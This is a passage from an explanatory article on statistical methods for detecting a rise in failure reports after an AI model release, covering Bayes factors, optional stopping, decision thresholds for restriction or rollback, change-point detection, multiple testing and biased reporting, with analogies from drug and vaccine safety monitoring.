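A posterior probability of 0.988 and a Bayes factor of 4.7 are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The posterior probability compares ratios above 1 with ratios below 1, and it is high because 19 reports make a ratio below 1 very unlikely. The Bayes factor uses a ratio of exactly 1 as its null hypothesis, a value to which the Gamma(2, 2) prior gives zero probability. Among the ratios that don't count as a rise, 1 is also the hardest to rule out, because it predicts 19 reports better than any lower ratio does.

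The alternative also gets less support from the data because it spreads its prior over many ratios. The best-fitting ratio, 1.9, makes the data 24 times as probable as a ratio of 1 does. However, 59% of the Gamma(2, 2) prior lies below 1, where 19 reports are even less probable than at 1, and including those ratios lowers the average probability of the data under the alternative.

The same data and prior give three different Bayes factors, depending on the hypotheses:

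| Null hypothesis | Alternative | Bayes factor for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio exactly 1 | Any ratio, higher or lower | 4.7 |
| Ratio exactly 1 | Ratio above 1 | 11 |
| Ratio 1 or below | Ratio above 1 | 125 |

An operator who adopts a threshold of 20 therefore has to say which comparison it applies to. The middle row fits most model releases best, since many updates don't change the rate of a given kind of failure and the operator wants an alarm only if that rate rises.

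The operator turns a Bayes factor into a probability by multiplying it by the prior odds and converting the resulting odds to a probability. If one new model in ten has a raised failure rate, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A Bayes factor of 11 then gives a 55% probability that the model's rate is raised, and a factor of 20 gives 69%.

### The dispute over repeated looks

Bu and colleagues favour the posterior rule partly because it needs no fixed schedule. A monitor who continues longer than planned can update the posterior again as new data arrive. In one of their simulations, a monitor planned MaxSPRT for 12 monthly looks but continued to 24 because data were still arriving, and the false alarm rate rose from the planned 5% to 6.6%.

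The argument that this is legitimate rests on the stopping rule principle, that conclusions should depend on the data and not on the rule that ended their collection. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace it to Barnard's work in the 1940s and give a short proof that posterior probabilities satisfy it. The data determine whether the rule ends collection at that point, so the probability of stopping, given the data, is 1 under both hypotheses and cancels from the ratio. Edwards and colleagues concluded in 1963 that a Bayesian may properly "collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) says that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the Bayes factor is the measure of evidence.

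Posterior probabilities also stay calibrated when the data are checked repeatedly. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who drew data from two hypotheses and kept sampling until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or he had 25 observations. Among runs that ended with given odds, the ratio of runs produced by one hypothesis to runs produced by the other was about equal to those odds. If the ratios of the operator's new models vary as the prior assumes, at most 5% of alarms at the 0.95 threshold would concern models that are no worse, however often the operator checked.

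A frequentist asks how often the rule raises an alarm for a model whose report rate hasn't changed. With the Gamma(2, 2) prior and a 0.95 threshold, one check on day 10 would raise a false alarm 2.7% of the time. Daily checks for 20 days would raise one about 10% of the time, and if monitoring never ended, a false alarm would be certain. With a much laxer threshold of 0.8, three reports on the first day would be enough to raise an alarm, and an unchanged model produces that many 8% of the time.

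Both calculations are correct. The Bayesian one averages over all the ratios in the prior, while the frequentist one holds the ratio at 1. They conflict in practice when the prior is wrong. Suppose only 10 of every 100 new models have doubled failure rates and the other 90 are unchanged. Over 20 days of daily checks, the 0.95 rule would flag nearly all of the 10 worse models and about 9 of the 90 unchanged ones, so almost half of its alarms would be false.

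De Heide and Grünwald attribute the problem to priors that people adopt for convenience. They argue that someone can claim full protection against optional stopping only if their prior matches their real beliefs closely enough that they would accept bets on it. Few operators could say that Gamma(2, 2) matches their beliefs that closely. An operator with records of many past releases could base the prior on them. Without such records, the operator can simulate the rule on an unchanged model and raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is tolerable. This gives up some of the simplicity of the Bayesian approach but keeps the posterior as a readable statistic.

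### Running two models side by side

The count rule requires a known failure rate for the old model. An operator that keeps the old model running for some users can avoid this requirement by tracking which model each report came from. Let R be the new model's failure rate divided by the old model's. If the two models have equal exposure, a report comes from the new one with probability R/(1 + R), which is one half if the rates are equal and two-thirds if the new rate is double. The prior for this probability is a beta distribution instead of a gamma. If x of n reports come from the new model, a Beta(c, d) prior becomes a Beta(c + x, d + n − x) posterior.

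Wang and Boukai (2025) developed this version in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* and applied it to 24 successive looks at side effects of the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccine. At the 18th look there were 218 events, 130 in the vaccinated group and 88 in an equal comparison group. With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor against equal risks was 4.9 when the alternative allowed a difference in either direction. The Bayes factor for higher risk in the vaccinated group, against equal or lower risk, was about 450.

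They also report a factor of 4.9 for an exact null against higher risk only. Their formula for that case keeps only the higher-risk half of the prior but doesn't rescale it to total 1. Rescaling would raise the factor to about 9.7. The pattern would then match the running example, where the three comparisons gave 4.7, 11 and 125.

Wang and Boukai stop when the Bayes factor exceeds 3.16, the level labeled "substantial" on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale. Against an exact null, this rule ends monitoring at look 18, one look before a frequentist test by Silva, Kulldorff and Yih on the same data. Against the broader null of equal or lower risk, it ends monitoring at look 14, with 91 events in the vaccinated group and 81 in the other. In a single look, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about a quarter of the time, so few operators would want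 to withdraw a model on that evidence.

They also offer a modified test with a no-decision zone, which they take from earlier work by Berger, Boukai and Wang. A plain Bayesian test must accept one hypothesis or the other, even when the Bayes factor is close to 1. The modified test accepts neither while the factor lies between two limits. In the test for any difference, the data at look 15 favoured equal risks by a factor of 2.4, but accepting equal risks required a factor of about 3.9, so the test made no decision. For a company, making no decision corresponds to keeping a restriction in place while it investigates.

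The limits also allow the posterior probability of error outside the zone to be read as a *conditional error probability*, meaning the long-run error rate among results with the same strength of evidence. This distinguishes barely significant results from overwhelming ones, which a standard 5% error rate groups together. In the vaccine data, the conditional probability that rejecting equal risks was a mistake was 31% at look 17, then fell to 17%, 9% and 4% at the next three looks.

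This brings the two schools closer, but it doesn't settle the dispute over repeated looks. Wang and Boukai calculate the limits separately for each look, as if the number of events had been fixed in advance, and rely on the stopping rule principle to extend the results to sequential use. Their conditional error probabilities don't control the chance of at least one false alarm across all 24 looks.

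### What Ville's inequality guarantees

A Bayes factor against a null hypothesis that specifies a single exact rate has a frequentist guarantee without any adjustment. If the null is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. The open-ended SPRT has the same anytime-valid guarantee.

Under the null hypothesis, the Bayes factor has an average value of 1 at every look. This average is the sum, over all possible counts, of each count's probability under the null times its Bayes factor. Each product equals the count's probability under the alternative, and these probabilities add up to 1. The factor therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and no stopping strategy can push its average above 1. If an operator stops as soon as the factor reaches 20, every run that ends in an alarm has a factor of at least 20, so at most one run in 20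 can end that way without pushing the average above 1.

This is a case of Ville's inequality. In the general version, if a quantity starts at 1, never goes negative and is never expected to rise, whatever has happened so far, the chance that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) uses this version and covers many alternatives at once by spreading weights over a grid of them, much as the operator's prior spreads probability over rate ratios.

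The guarantee holds for any prior on the alternative, as long as the operator chooses the prior before seeing the reports. A poor choice delays the alarm for a bad model but can't raise the false alarm rate above 5%. The open-ended SPRT in effect puts all of its prior on a single ratio. Averaging over many ratios protects the operator if that ratio is wrong.

This protection slows the alarm somewhat. With the Gamma(2, 2) alternative, reaching a Bayes factor of 20 on day 10 takes 22 reports, compared with 20 for the 20-day MaxSPRT plan and 17 for the 0.95 posterior rule. If two reports arrive every day, the Bayes factor alarm comes on day 13. Limiting the alternative to ratios above 1 brings it forward to day 11, with the same 5% guarantee.

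*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies related anytime-valid sequential tests to new software releases. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) covers events whose rate changes over time, as the rate of failure reports does when usage rises and falls.

### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality limits alarms when the ratio is exactly 1, but a new model may also be better than the old one. If the alternative includes ratios below 1, an improvement can trigger the alarm. For example, at the first look in the vaccine data, only 1 of 12 events was in the vaccinated group, and Wang and Boukai's Bayes factor for a difference in risk was 26, above a threshold of 20. An alternative limited to ratios above 1 avoids this. The 5% bound then also covers every ratio below 1, because a lower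 failure rate makes high counts rarer.

Replacing the exact null with a composite one, which spreads a prior over all ratios up to 1, weakens the guarantee. Hendriksen and colleagues show that the bound then holds on average over that prior, but not necessarily for each rate within it. A ratio of exactly 1 is the worst case for the operator, and it may well be the most common case. In the running example, a Bayes factor of 20 for "above 1" against "1 or below" corresponds to a posterior probability of only 0.93, which is laxer than the 0.95 rule. That rule already gives a false alarm about 10% of the time over 20 daily checks.

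An uncertain baseline also makes the null composite, because "no change" could mean any of several report rates. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that special priors restore the guarantee for some problems with composite nulls, such as normal data with unknown variance, if the stopping rule meets an extra condition. For counts, the operator can run both models side by side. If the two have equal failure rates and detection probabilities, each report is equally likely to come from either model, whatever the common rate is, so the null is no longer composite.

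None of this protects against a wrong model of the reports. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the effect for a method that makes an assumption about average behaviour. If that assumption has probability δ of failing at some point, the guaranteed upper limit on the false alarm probability rises from a to a + δ. An operator whose test has a 5% limit, and whose assumptions have a 10% chance of being wrong, can therefore guarantee only a 15% limit.

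The bound gives no guarantee if the assumptions are certainly wrong. Suppose a more visible report button increases reports by 20% while the failure rate stays the same. As reports accumulate, the Bayes factor against a ratio of 1 will grow without limit, and the operator will become more and more confident, wrongly, that the model is worse. Bu and colleagues use negative controls, outcomes that the vaccine is not believed to affect, to estimate such biases and adjust the posterior for them.

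## Weighing false alarms against delay

The common posterior thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 are conventions. To justify a threshold for a particular model, the operator has to compare the losses from a needless rollback with the harm from leaving a worse model in service.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the new model is harmful, which might mean that its failure rate has risen by more than half. Suppose the operator can only roll the model back or keep it until the next look. F is the cost of rolling back a sound model, and M is the cost of leaving a harmful one in service until the next look. The expected costs are:

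rolling back: (1 − p)F

keeping the model: pM

Rolling back is cheaper when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, so the operator should roll back when:

p > F/(F + M)

If leaving a harmful model in service (M) is nine times as bad as a needless rollback (F), the threshold is 0.10. Most rollbacks at that probability would be needless, but nine needless rollbacks do no more harm than one miss. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if a needless rollback is 19 times as bad as a miss. For thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8, it would have to be 9 and 4 times as bad, respectively.

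Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspected lung tumour, where they want to be almost sure before starting chemotherapy. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for ovarian cancer surgery, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. It puts this at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a treated one and 5% for a needless operation. Treating a real cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, and the threshold for operating is a cancer probability of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

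As in that example, M should be the difference in loss between leaving a harmful model in service and withdrawing it, because even a justified rollback disrupts users.

M also depends on how often the operator reviews the reports. Suppose a harmful model does a third as much damage in a day as a needless rollback does. With weekly reviews, M is 7/3 of F and the threshold is 0.30. With daily reviews, the threshold is 0.75, because the operator can reconsider the next day. The formula assumes that the next review will show whether the model is harmful. If one more day of reports is unlikely to show that, M should cover the whole time the operator would need to find out.

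Few companies could put exact figures on F and M, but they can often judge whether one is more than a given multiple of the other. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from p and asking whether the cost of wrongly doing nothing is more than (1 − p)/p times the cost of acting needlessly. In the running example, 19 reports in 10 days gave a 73% probability that the rate had risen by more than half. The operator should then roll back unless a needless rollback would cost more than 2.7 times as much as a miss.

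The formula treats every harmful model as equally harmful. *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling*, which deals with flagging hospitals for high death rates, also considers losses that grow with the size of the error. An operator of an AI model can estimate the size of the harm from the posterior mean of the rate ratio, which was 1.75 after the 19 reports. If the old model failed 10 times a day, the operator would expect 7.5 extra failures each day the new model stayed in service, and could compare them with the harm a rollback would cause.

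### Investigating, restricting and rolling back

When the operator has milder options than rollback, each step up has its own threshold. In this invented example, a harmful model in full service does 100 units of damage before the next review. Restriction halves the damage but causes 10 units of disruption. Rollback prevents all of the damage but causes 40 units of disruption.

| Action | Cost if the model is sound | Cost if the model is harmful |
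|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 10 | 60 |
| Roll back | 40 | 40 |

Restricting instead of continuing adds 10 units of loss if the model is sound and prevents 40 if it is harmful, so restriction is justified once the probability that the model is harmful exceeds 10/(10 + 40), or 0.20. Rolling back instead of restricting adds 30 units if the model is sound and prevents 20 if it is harmful, which gives a threshold of 0.60. If restriction were impossible, the operator would roll back at 0.40. Having the option to restrict therefore lets the operator act sooner and makes full rollbacks rarer.

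With the Gamma(2, 2) prior and "harmful" defined as a rise of more than 50%, 13 reports by day 10 would justify a restriction and 18 would justify a rollback. The thresholds by day 5 are 7 and 10. The prior probability of such a rise is very close to 20%, so given these losses, the operator would be nearly indifferent between a full launch and a restricted one.

Unlike the other actions, investigation is valuable for what the operator learns. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical version in 1980. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes their rule: a doctor does nothing when the probability of disease is below a "test threshold", treats without testing when it is above a "treatment threshold", and orders a test in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both thresholds from the costs of treatment and the accuracy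 of the test.

Suppose an operator can only continue or roll back, at the costs in the table, but can first rerun the reported prompts on both models. This check costs 2 units and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Following its result has an expected cost of 6 + 42p, compared with 100p for continuing and 40 for rolling back at once, so checking first has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.10 and 0.81. If a harmful model does 10 units of damage while the check runs, this range narrows to 0.125–0.65. Above 0.65, rolling back first and investigating afterwards has the lowest expected cost.

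### When one more batch is worth the wait

Waiting for more reports helps only if they might change the decision. Bassi, Berkhof and colleagues (2020) turn this into a stopping rule in *Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials*. After each batch of patients, they compare the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding after one more batch, including the loss from running that batch. If each batch adds a loss of C and a wrong final choice adds a loss of Q, the trial stops once another batch would raise the probability of a correct choice by less than C/Q.

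Suppose the old model drew one failure report a day, and the operator thinks the new model's failure rate is equally likely to be the same or double. Rolling back a sound model causes a loss of 40 units, and keeping a harmful one permanently causes a loss 60 units greater than withdrawing it now. Rolling back immediately has an expected loss of 20. If the operator waits a day and receives no reports, the probability of a doubling falls to 27%, and the operator keeps the model. Any report leaves the probability above 40%, the threshold for rolling back. Deciding after that day lowers the expected loss by 3.3, to 16.7, before counting any harm during the wait. Since the model has a 50% chance of being harmful, waiting is worthwhile only if a day of harmful service causes a loss of less than 6.6.

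If the probability starts at 90%, even a day without reports would lower it only to 77%, so that day's data couldn't change the decision and waiting for it would only add harm. But three days without reports would lower the probability to 31%. A rule that looks only one batch ahead can therefore stop too early, though it avoids the heavy computation of planning over all future batches.

### Shiryaev's problem

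The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the problem of when to raise an alarm for a change at an unknown date, in work that *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) dates from 1961 onwards. The operator chooses an alarm rule to minimize:

chance that the alarm comes before the change + c × average delay after the change

The cost of a false alarm is 1, and c is the cost of each day's delay on the same scale. The standard version assumes that on each day, if the change hasn't yet happened, it has the same probability ρ of happening. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the daily update of p, the probability that the change has already happened:

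before the day's reports: q = p + (1 − p)ρ

after the day's reports: new p = qL/(qL + 1 − q)

L is the likelihood ratio for that day's count. If the rate doubles from one report a day to two, a day with x reports gives L = 2^x/e. If ρ and the starting p are both 1%, a day with four reports raises p to 11%, and three more the next day raise it to 28%. A day without reports then lowers it to 13%.

Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm when p first reaches a fixed threshold. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) rewrites the problem in terms of p alone, which shows why the operator needs to track only p.

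In this version, the operator incurs a loss of cp for each day of waiting and 1 − p for raising the alarm. The probabilities of future reports also depend on the past only through p.

These two losses set a lower limit for the threshold. Waiting one more day adds an expected delay loss of cp, but with probability (1 − p)ρ the change happens that day and the alarm is no longer premature. This benefit doesn't depend on the day's reports, so the operator should keep watching at least until p reaches ρ/(ρ + c). If ρ is 1% and a day's delay is as bad as a hundredth of a false alarm, that limit is 0.50. The best threshold is higher because the reports are also informative, and the operator usually has to find it numerically.

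The operator can instead set a limit on false alarms. With a threshold of 0.9, at most 10% of alarms come before the change, provided the prior for its date is right. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) states that if the threshold makes the false-alarm probability equal to the limit, no other rule with the same limit has a shorter average delay.

Shiryaev's solution assumes that the rate after the change is known. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* covers event counts whose new rate is unknown. It gives that rate a prior too, so the operator has to track more than one number.

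The harm from delay may also grow faster than the delay itself, for example when one faulty answer feeds into later decisions. Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty, devised by the engineer Vincent Poor, in which the harm added by each day is a constant multiple of the harm added the day before. If each day adds 10% more harm than the last, 10 days do as much harm as 16 days at the first day's rate, and 20 days do as much as 57. The best test under this penalty is a CUSUM with a small constant added at every step, so that it reaches its threshold sooner.

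### Time between false alarms and delay

An operator with no prior for the date of a change can instead set the average time between false alarms, as with the CUSUM. Making false alarms rarer lengthens the shortest achievable delay. According to Halme and Koivunen, when false alarms are already rare, this delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average evidence gained each day after the change.

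In the running example, a doubled rate provides 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.39, units of evidence a day. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore adds ln 2/0.39, or about 1.8 days, to the delay, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 6 days. For a 50% rise, the daily evidence is only 0.11, so the same two changes add about 6 and 21 days. *Decision support for the quickest detection of critical COVID-19 phases* found the same pattern in simulations, where raising the threshold reduced the false alarm risk roughly exponentially and increased the delay roughly linearly.

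Tests with the same average time between false alarms can differ in how quickly they detect a change. Halme and Koivunen compared such tests on simulated measurements, with each test averaging one false alarm per 1,000 observations. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, as its optimality result predicts. This worst case occurred when the change came at the very start. Shiryaev's rule was faster for later changes. An operator might therefore prefer the CUSUM if the main worry is a faulty launch, or Shiryaev's rule if it is later updates.

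The operator can also match the minimum number of reports before an alarm to the size of rise that matters. When Kulldorff and Silva held the power to detect a 50% rise at 95%, the minimum that gave the fastest detection was ten reports for a 50% rise, six for a doubling, three for a tripling and two for a fourfold rise. A low minimum is therefore better if only a large rise would be dangerous enough to justify a rollback.

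### Watching many kinds of failure

Suppose an operator tracks 200 kinds of failure, and the new model has raised the rates of 10 of them. If the test for each kind has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the operator should expect 8 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. More than half of the alarms would be false even though every test works as designed.

The obvious remedy is a stricter level for each kind. The table shows its effect for a single test at a fixed date, using a normal approximation.

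| False alarm rate per kind | True alarms | False alarms | Data needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 1 times |
| 0.5% | 4.6 | 0.95 | 1.9 times |
| 0.025% | 1.6 | 0.05 | 3.0 times |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of kinds. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the operator either misses most of the raised rates or waits three times as long.

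A less strict remedy limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, adapt this idea to continuous monitoring with a method they call e-d-BH. It flags a group of r streams if each has at least 1/r of the evidence that Bonferroni would require, so strong evidence of several changes makes it easier to flag another. They simulated 100 streams over 400 observations, with some streams changing at observation 101:

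| Method | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Average delay to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Average delay to flag 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

Delays are measured in observations after the change. In this simulation, e-d-BH had the same false alarm risk as Bonferroni when nothing changed, and its speed advantage grew with the number of changed streams.

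A limit on the false discovery rate at each fixed date doesn't protect an operator that acts on the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a method with a 5% limit of that kind, and it raised an alarm in 91% of runs in which nothing had changed. They also prove that no rule with a finite average time between false alarms can avoid this, because if nothing ever changes, everything the rule flags at its first alarm is false. They therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. An operator that wants a 5% limit over 400 days would set the rate at 0.05/400 per day.

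Bayesian rules account for the number of kinds of failure through the prior. If 10 of 200 kinds have raised rates, each kind starts with a 5% probability of being one of them, and an alarm from the uncorrected test increases that probability to 46%. Given the costs in the earlier table, a 46% probability justifies a restriction but not a full rollback. Halme and Koivunen report that using a single posterior threshold for all streams also limits the false discovery rate if the priors are right.

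A rollback withdraws the whole model, so the operator may not need to know which kind of failure has increased, and one alarm based on all kinds together can be enough. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that such pooled tests usually raised the alarm sooner, especially when many streams had changed. To restrict a single feature, however, the operator has to know where the problem is.

Another remedy is to require confirmation. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* declares an outbreak only when the probability stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive days. A two-day requirement removes many one-day spikes, but it delays every genuine alarm by at least a day.

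### Costs the simple rule leaves out

F differs between users. A casual user may barely notice a rollback, but it could break the product of a business that has rebuilt its software around the new model. The operator can calculate a separate threshold for each group and roll the groups back at different times.

A rollback also restores the old version's faults. If F and M each equal the harm of 10 failures, the threshold is 0.50. But if the new model also fixed a fault that caused 8 equally serious failures in the same period, a rollback brings those 8 back whether or not the new model is harmful. F then rises to 18, M falls to 2, and the threshold becomes 0.90. If the old fault is a security hole that attackers already know about, restricting the new model may be safer than rolling it back.

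False alarms also weaken later monitoring. According to the outbreak study, frequent false alarms are expensive and make the public distrust the system. If reviewers ignore half of all alarms, a test with 80% power effectively has 40%. Where reviewers are scarce, a false alarm can delay work on a real one. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about health systems with long waiting lists, where a false positive does more harm because it delays care for someone who needs it.

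M includes irreversible harm, which can make it very large. If M is 999 times F, the threshold is 0.001, and few new models could start with a probability of harm that low. The operator then can't rely on counting reports after release, and has to either lower the probability through testing first or launch with the dangerous feature switched off.

### Restoring service

If the operator used the same threshold for withdrawal and return, a probability hovering around it would switch users back and forth between models. Each switch has a cost, S, in engineering work and disruption. Let B be the benefit that a sound new model would bring before the next look, which is lost while the model is out of service. Counting only the time until the next look, the operator should:

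roll back when p > (B + S)/(B + M)

restore when p < (B − S)/(B + M)

With B = 40, M = 60 and no switching cost, both thresholds are 0.40. With S = 10, the operator rolls back above 0.50, restores below 0.30, and keeps whichever model is in service in between. If each decision is likely to stand for several looks, the operator can spread S over them, which narrows the gap between the thresholds.

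Evidence for restoring a model is also harder to collect, because a withdrawn model produces no reports. By contrast, officials in an epidemic can still count cases after imposing restrictions. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, found that epidemic restrictions are harder to start on time than to end on time. During growth, missed cases and late reports both make the count cross the threshold later, but during decline their effects partly cancel. If officials see half of all infections, one doubling time late, they detect growth two doubling times late but an equally fast decline with no delay. An AI operator can't count on this advantage after a full rollback.

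The operator can instead return a repaired model to a small share of users, but evidence then builds up slowly. Suppose the operator starts again from the Gamma(2, 2) prior and reports arrive at exactly the old model's rate. The probability that the repaired model's rate is more than 50% above the old one falls below 5% after 11 days at full traffic, or 110 days at a tenth of the traffic. At the lower traffic level, ten days without a report would be only 2.7 times as probable for a sound model as for one with double the old rate.

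An operator that checks every day and restores the model as soon as the figures look good will sometimes restore it because failures were low by chance. It can reduce this risk by setting the required exposure before the trial begins and raising the model's share of traffic in steps. It can also rerun the prompts that caused the original failures, which tests the repair without exposing users to the model.

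## How incomplete and biased reporting distorts an alarm

The tests and thresholds above count reports, but the operator wants to know about failures. Dividing the reports received by the expected count gives an apparent ratio, which depends on more than the failure rate:

apparent ratio = true rate ratio × (detection probability now / detection probability in the comparison period)

More data reduce the chance error in the apparent ratio, but they do nothing about a change in the detection probability.

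### Constant under-reporting

Suppose one failure in ten produces a report under both models. The old model in the running example fails 10 times per million sessions, which produces 1 report. A new model that fails 20 times produces 2. The ratio of new to old is 2 whether the operator counts failures or reports, because the reporting rate is the same for both models and cancels.

Under-reporting still delays the alarm. If every failure produced a report, the operator would expect 10 reports a day instead of the 1 expected at 10% detection, and evidence would accumulate ten times as fast. Under the 20-day MaxSPRT plan at 10% detection, a doubled failure rate triggers an alarm after about 7 days on average, by which time about 70 extra failures have occurred. With full detection, the same evidence would arrive in about 17 hours, after about 7 extra failures.

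Drug safety monitors often work with detection probabilities this low. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a British estimate that 10% or less of adverse drug reactions were formally reported, and a systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, although staff at one Australian centre reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the true extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions.

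Pooling reports of different kinds of failure can understate an increase in failures when users report some kinds less often than others. Suppose users report 40% of obvious failures, such as abusive answers, but only 2% of subtle ones, such as wrong citations. Per million sessions, the old model has 2 obvious failures and 10 subtle ones, which produce 1 report on average. The new model has 2 obvious failures and 30 subtle ones, which produce 1.4. Total failures have risen by a factor of 2.7, but reports have risen by only 40%, even though users still report the same share of each kind. Counting the two kinds separately avoids this error.

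### Changed reporting

If publicity raises the detection probability from 5% to 10%, reports double even though the model has not changed. MaxSPRT treats this like a doubled failure rate, so the 20-day plan would raise an alarm 92% of the time. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists media attention, regulatory warnings and active monitoring projects as causes of such increases.

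A change of medicine in New Zealand shows how much news coverage can raise the number of reports. In 2017 its drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that reached the national monitoring centre. The centre received an average of 6 a month before any news coverage. The average rose to about 26 a month around the time of three newspaper and online articles, and to 79 a month over four months in which television news ran four items. Reports then fell nearly to their original level, although patients were still taking the same generic.

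Some of this rise may reflect an actual increase in symptoms rather than a change in detection. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. Similarly, users who read about an AI model's failure can try to reproduce it. The resulting failures are real, but they come from a change in how people use the model, which a count of sessions won't show.

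The coverage also affected which symptoms people reported. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, while reports of dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. An operator that sees unrelated complaints rise together should suspect a change in reporting, which is the idea behind negative controls.

Novelty can have a similar effect. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that reporting may differ between a recently launched drug and one that doctors have known for decades, and that nobody can tell from the number of reports how much each such influence contributed. An operator can reduce this problem by comparing reports from the new model's first weeks with reports from the old model's first weeks instead of its last weeks.

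A fall in reporting can hide a real increase in failures. If the failure rate doubles while detection drops from 10% to 5%, the apparent ratio is 1. The SPRT would then probably accept the worse model, after about a week on average. Detection might drop because the company moved the report button or because users gave up complaining.

People may also fail to connect a problem with a change they don't know about. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a thyroid medicine whose composition changed in February 2011. Clinicians heard from patients with hormonal problems but didn't know about the new formulation, so they didn't attribute the problems to it. The health ministry received reports of only some of the cases. A business that builds on an AI model could similarly blame its own software for failures caused by an unannounced update to the model.

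### Thresholds taken from pre-release estimates

The detection probability cancels only if the comparison rate is also a rate of reports. An operator without a record of reports may instead estimate the failure rate from tests. Suppose the tests suggest 20 failures per million sessions and the operator assumes a detection probability of 10%, so it expects 2 reports per million. If the true detection probability is 5%, a model with double the estimated failure rate also produces 2 reports, and the increase raises no alarm. If it is 20%, a model that fails as often as the tests suggested produces 4 reports and looks twice as bad as expected.

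Drug safety reviewers face the same problem when they compare voluntary reports with the rate of an illness in the general population. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* calls this "a crude exercise", because people under-report reactions and drug companies often have to estimate the number of patients from sales. An AI company can usually measure its exposure much better from its own logs. But an error in the comparison rate affects the ratio as much as an error in detection does, and *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* warns that the distortion can be substantial.

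The observed and expected rates must also count the same kind of event. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, review how COVID-19 vaccine makers compared reports with expected counts. One regulator asked a manufacturer to include sepsis when searching for cases of multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a rare condition that can follow infection. The syndrome affects roughly 0.5 to 2 in 100,000 children a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 in 100,000 adults, which made the resulting ratio uninterpretable. An operator would make the same mistake if it tested a model only for dangerous drug doses before release and then counted every complaint about medical advice.

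### False reports

Some reports describe no failure at all. If they arrive at a steady rate, they pull the apparent ratio towards 1. Let g be the genuine share of the reports in the comparison period:

apparent ratio = gR + (1 − g)

If half of the old model's reports were false, g is 0.5 and a true doubling appears as a ratio of 1.5. The 20-day MaxSPRT plan would then miss the doubling more than half the time.

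Reviewing reports to remove false ones before counting is worthwhile even though it shrinks the count. If an operator normally expects 1 report a day and half are false, a doubling of the true failure rate raises the log likelihood ratio in favour of the doubled rate by an average of 0.11 a day. Removing the false reports halves the normal expected count but increases this average to 0.19 a day.

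The operator has to count reports by the same standard for both models. In the running example, the old model's rate of 1 report per million sessions covers confirmed reports only. If half of incoming reports are false and the operator counts the new model's reports without reviewing them, an equally reliable new model will appear to fail twice as often. Similarly, Serradell and colleagues say that vaccine manufacturers had too little time and information to check cases against medical definitions, so they counted every case that matched their search terms, which probably inflated the totals.

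False reports can also come in bursts. A widely shared screenshot of another company's model might produce ten complaints in a day, and five reports on the first day are enough to trigger a MaxSPRT alarm.

### Late reports

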